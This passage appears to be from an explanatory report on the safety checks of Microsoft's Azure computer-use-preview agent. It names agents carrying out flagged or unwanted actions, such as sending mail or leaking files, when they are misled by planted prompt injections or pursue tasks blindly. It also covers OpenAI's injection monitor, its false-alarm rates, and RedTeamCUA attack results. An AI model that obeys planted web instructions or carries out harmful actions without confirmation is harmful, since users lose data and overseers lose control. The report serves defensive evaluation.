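3. If the person approves, the program clicks and takes a new screenshot.
4. The program sends the screenshot back with a copy of the warning, now listed as acknowledged.
5. The model proposes its next action.

The program sends the acknowledgement with the screenshot taken after the click, so the service receives the approval only after the click has happened. The service can refuse to continue the task, but it can't block the flagged click, because the program already has the coordinates. If the click was on an email's Send button, the email has already been sent. The acknowledgement also contains no proof that a person was involved.

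Microsoft tells developers to refer every flagged action to the end user. For the first two checks, the user should confirm that the model is behaving as intended. For a sensitive domain, someone should be actively watching. Microsoft calls this "watch mode" and leaves developers to build it. OpenAI built a watch mode into Operator, which paused on certain sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page.

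### The sample code

According to autotaker's log, Microsoft's Playwright script was added to the how-to article in late May 2025. The script correctly asks for confirmation before it clicks. It prints the warning and the question "Do you want to proceed? (y/n)", and any answer other than "y" ends the run. It also sends the page address with each new screenshot, so all three checks can work after the first request. After five rounds it stops and returns control to the user.

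The script still gives that person little information to decide with, because it prints the type and position of the proposed action only after they answer. They can see the browser window and sometimes a short summary of the model's reasoning, but not where the click will land. Typing "y" once accepts every warning attached to the action. If an action has no warning, the script runs it without asking, even if it is a click on Send.

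The script also mishandles questions from the model. A request for confirmation arrives as text with no action attached, so the script ends the run and prompts for a new task. That task starts a new conversation without the earlier history, so the person can't just reply "yes". They may not even see the question, because the script prints only output labelled "text", while a sample response elsewhere in Microsoft's documentation labels the model's messages "message".

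Microsoft's Agent Service article of May 2026 includes a Python sample with no step for handling flagged actions. The program runs for up to ten rounds but never reads the list of pending checks or sends a page address. This is harmless in the sample, which runs on stored pictures, but a developer might replace the pictures with a real machine and keep the rest of the code. If a check then fired, the program would carry out the flagged action without alerting anyone, and would then presumably get stuck because the acknowledgement was missing. The quickest fix would be to acknowledge every check automatically.

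Copilot Studio customers didn't have to write their own review step. According to a June 2026 copy of Microsoft's FAQ for the product, a customer names one or more reviewers on a settings page. If the model detects instructions that may be malicious, Copilot Studio notifies the reviewers, who decide whether the run continues. The agent can also pause when a value is missing or an instruction is ambiguous. A reviewer responds by email or in Copilot Studio, and the run resumes from the step where it stopped.

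Microsoft warns that these requests for clarification depend on the model's behaviour, so they may not come when a person would want one, and tells customers not to treat them as a fail-safe. The customer also has to turn on supervision by naming a reviewer. But the pause is built into the product, whereas on Azure it existed only if the customer's developer had written it.

### OpenAI's own tests

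Microsoft's catalogue entry refers customers to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) for details of the model's safety. OpenAI published the card in January 2025 and added a section on the developer version on 11 March. The added section contains no new safety measurements, so the card's figures come from the work on Operator.

To test for prompt injection, OpenAI used 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. The model followed the planted instruction in 62% of them with no protections, in 47% with only written instructions to resist, and in 23% in its final form. OpenAI reviewed those final failures, about seven scenarios, by hand and found only one truly concerning. The results show that training helped and that the model still needed another safeguard to catch what it missed. Because the test had so few cases, all taken from known failures, the 23% does not estimate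 how often an attack would work on a customer's system.

Operator used a separate monitor that paused the run when it suspected a prompt injection. It caught all but one of 77 attempts from OpenAI's testing sessions, and the model didn't fall for the one the monitor missed. OpenAI had raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in one day after testers found new attacks. That speed is encouraging, but the jump also suggests that the 99% rate applies mainly to attacks OpenAI already knew about.

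The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. That rate is low, but a task can involve many screens. If false alarms were independent, a harmless task of 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of triggering at least one. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, a reviewer would see about 34 false warnings for each true one. Reviewers may well start to press "y" without looking.

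OpenAI also tested the model for ordinary mistakes. Without protections, the model made 13 errors on 100 prompts of the kind OpenAI expected from users. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking for confirmation reduced this risk by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the final model asked for confirmation 92% of the time.

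How much of this applied on Azure depended partly on the customer. OpenAI wrote that it had carried the prompt injection and sensitive domain checks over to the developer version. That version also kept the model's training. But OpenAI could enforce a pause in Operator because it ran the browser, whereas Azure customers ran their own. Developers could also change the system message, the standing instructions given to the model, and OpenAI said this made the model's refusals easier to get around.

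On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3 but kept the developer version, computer-use-preview, on GPT-4o. Tests of Operator after that date are therefore weak evidence about computer-use-preview.

### RedTeamCUA

Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about the Azure service in *RedTeamCUA*. Their results table calls the model "Operator", but they accessed it through the Azure OpenAI interface, so they almost certainly tested computer-use-preview and its safety checks rather than OpenAI's consumer product.

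The researchers built a closed test environment from an Ubuntu computer and copies of three kinds of website for forums, chat and file sharing. The user's request was always harmless, such as installing software, while the attacker wanted the model to leak files, damage them or disrupt the computer. The researchers paired nine user tasks with 24 attack goals and made four versions of each pair, which gave 864 examples. In the main test, the model started on the page where the attacker had planted text and had ten steps. The researchers ran each example three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

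The testers scored the model in two ways. In the first, an attack counted as stopped if any safety check was triggered, as if a reviewer had refused to go on, or if the model asked for confirmation while pursuing the attacker's goal. In the second, the user approved everything, which simulated a person who wasn't paying attention.

| Attack success rate | Checks stop the attack | User approves everything |
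|---|---|---|
| All 864 examples | 7.57% | 30.89% |
| Vague request from the user | 10.09% | 41.37% |
| Detailed request from the user | 5.20% | 21.10% |
| 50 high-risk examples, starting at the planted text | 46% | 94% |
| The same 50, starting from the beginning | 10% | 42% |

Attacks on computer-use-preview succeeded about four times as often when the user approved everything. With its checks working, it was the most attack-resistant model in the main test. By comparison, 42.93% of attacks succeeded against the computer-use version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without a reviewer, computer-use-preview's advantage over Claude was much smaller.

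Of the 50 full-length runs, safety checks stopped 30 and the model's own requests for permission stopped three, while five attacks succeeded. When the user approved everything, 21 attacks succeeded. That is only 16 more, although the safeguards had stopped 33 runs, which suggests that around half of those runs would have ended without harm anyway. The sample is small, however, and results vary between runs. The researchers' breakdown puts all safety checks in one category, so it doesn't show how much the two domain checks contributed.

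For an Azure customer, 7.57% is close to a best case, because it applies only if the reviewer never dismisses a warning. The right-hand column applies to a program that acknowledges every warning. A program modelled on the Agent Service sample might fall between the two, since it would carry out the flagged action and then stall. These figures don't predict results in ordinary use, where most pages contain no attack.

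Customers could lower the risk in other ways. The table shows that detailed requests roughly halved the attacks' success rate. In a further test, where the model only had to find and report information, attacks succeeded in 1.39% of cases even when the user approved everything. Adding a warning about malicious web content to the system message also helped, but attacks on the 50 high-risk examples still succeeded about half the time when the user approved everything.

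### Mistakes without an attacker

The safety checks were designed mainly for hostile or unexpected websites and offer much less protection when the user's own request is the problem. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a task whether or not it is safe, sensible or possible. Several of them worked at Microsoft Research or on Microsoft's AI Red Team, so this evidence about a model Microsoft was selling came partly from within the company.

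The researchers wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three kinds of problem. In some, the context makes an otherwise harmless request harmful, as when a user asks the agent to share meeting notes that also contain private remarks. Others leave out something important, so the agent has to guess. The rest are contradictory or impossible. Another AI model judged whether the agent intended the unwanted action and whether it completed it. On a sample of 48 runs, its judgements matched those of human reviewers 93.75% of the time.

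The study included computer-use-preview among the nine models it tested. The model showed blind intent in 73.3% of the tasks, compared with an average of 80.8% for all nine models. It carried out the unwanted action in 43.3% of the tasks (39 of 90), compared with an average of 41.3%. Some of the other models had low rates on this second measure only because they were too weak to finish the tasks. Computer-use-preview did worst on tasks where the harm lay in the context, carrying out the unwanted action in two-thirds of them.

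These rates are high partly because the researchers dropped tasks that didn't reliably provoke the behaviour. They also ran the models in the standard OSWorld set-up, with up to 15 steps and both a screenshot and a text description of the screen. Although the study is good evidence that the weakness exists, it is a less reliable guide to how often a company would encounter it.

It also tested prompt instructions that any Azure customer could have used. Telling computer-use-preview to consider safety and context left its rate of blind intent unchanged at 73.3% and reduced its rate of completed unwanted actions only to 37.7%. Telling it to stop and reflect before every step worked better, lowering the two rates to 63.3% and 30.0%. The same instruction reduced blind intent in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from 63.3% to 21.1%. Because prompting helped computer-use-preview less, its customers had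 more reason to limit what the model could access.

### Newer models

More capable models have not always been safer against prompt injection. Liao and colleagues later ran their 50 high-risk examples on newer versions of Claude. Attacks succeeded in 83% of the valid runs with Claude Opus 4.5, because it was capable enough to complete tasks that weaker models had tried but failed to finish. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the attack in half of the runs and fell for it in the other half.

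Claude Opus 4.5 had very different results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Gray Swan AI's report on a public competition. In the competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in tests that covered coding and other tools as well as computer use. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for the most vulnerable model. The competition counted every attempt, including poor ones, while the 50 examples were those that had worked best on earlier models, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers chose the attacks.

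In *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026), Shuai Bai and colleagues reported RedTeamCUA results for four recent models. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.7% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 15.6%, their own Qwen-CUA in 16.4% and the earlier Qwen3.7 in 36.6%. Opus 4.8 also completed the most user tasks, so a general inability to complete tasks doesn't explain its low rate. The settings may differ from those used in 2025, so these results can't be compared closely with computer-use-preview's 7.57% and 30.89%.

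GPT-5.5's average also covers a wide range, from 4.2% on the chat service to 37.2% on the file-sharing service. The chat figure may make the model look safer than it is, because it completed fewer than a third of the user's tasks there. These results don't include GPT-5.4, the successor to computer-use-preview in Microsoft's documentation, but they give customers who moved to it little reason to drop the human reviewer.
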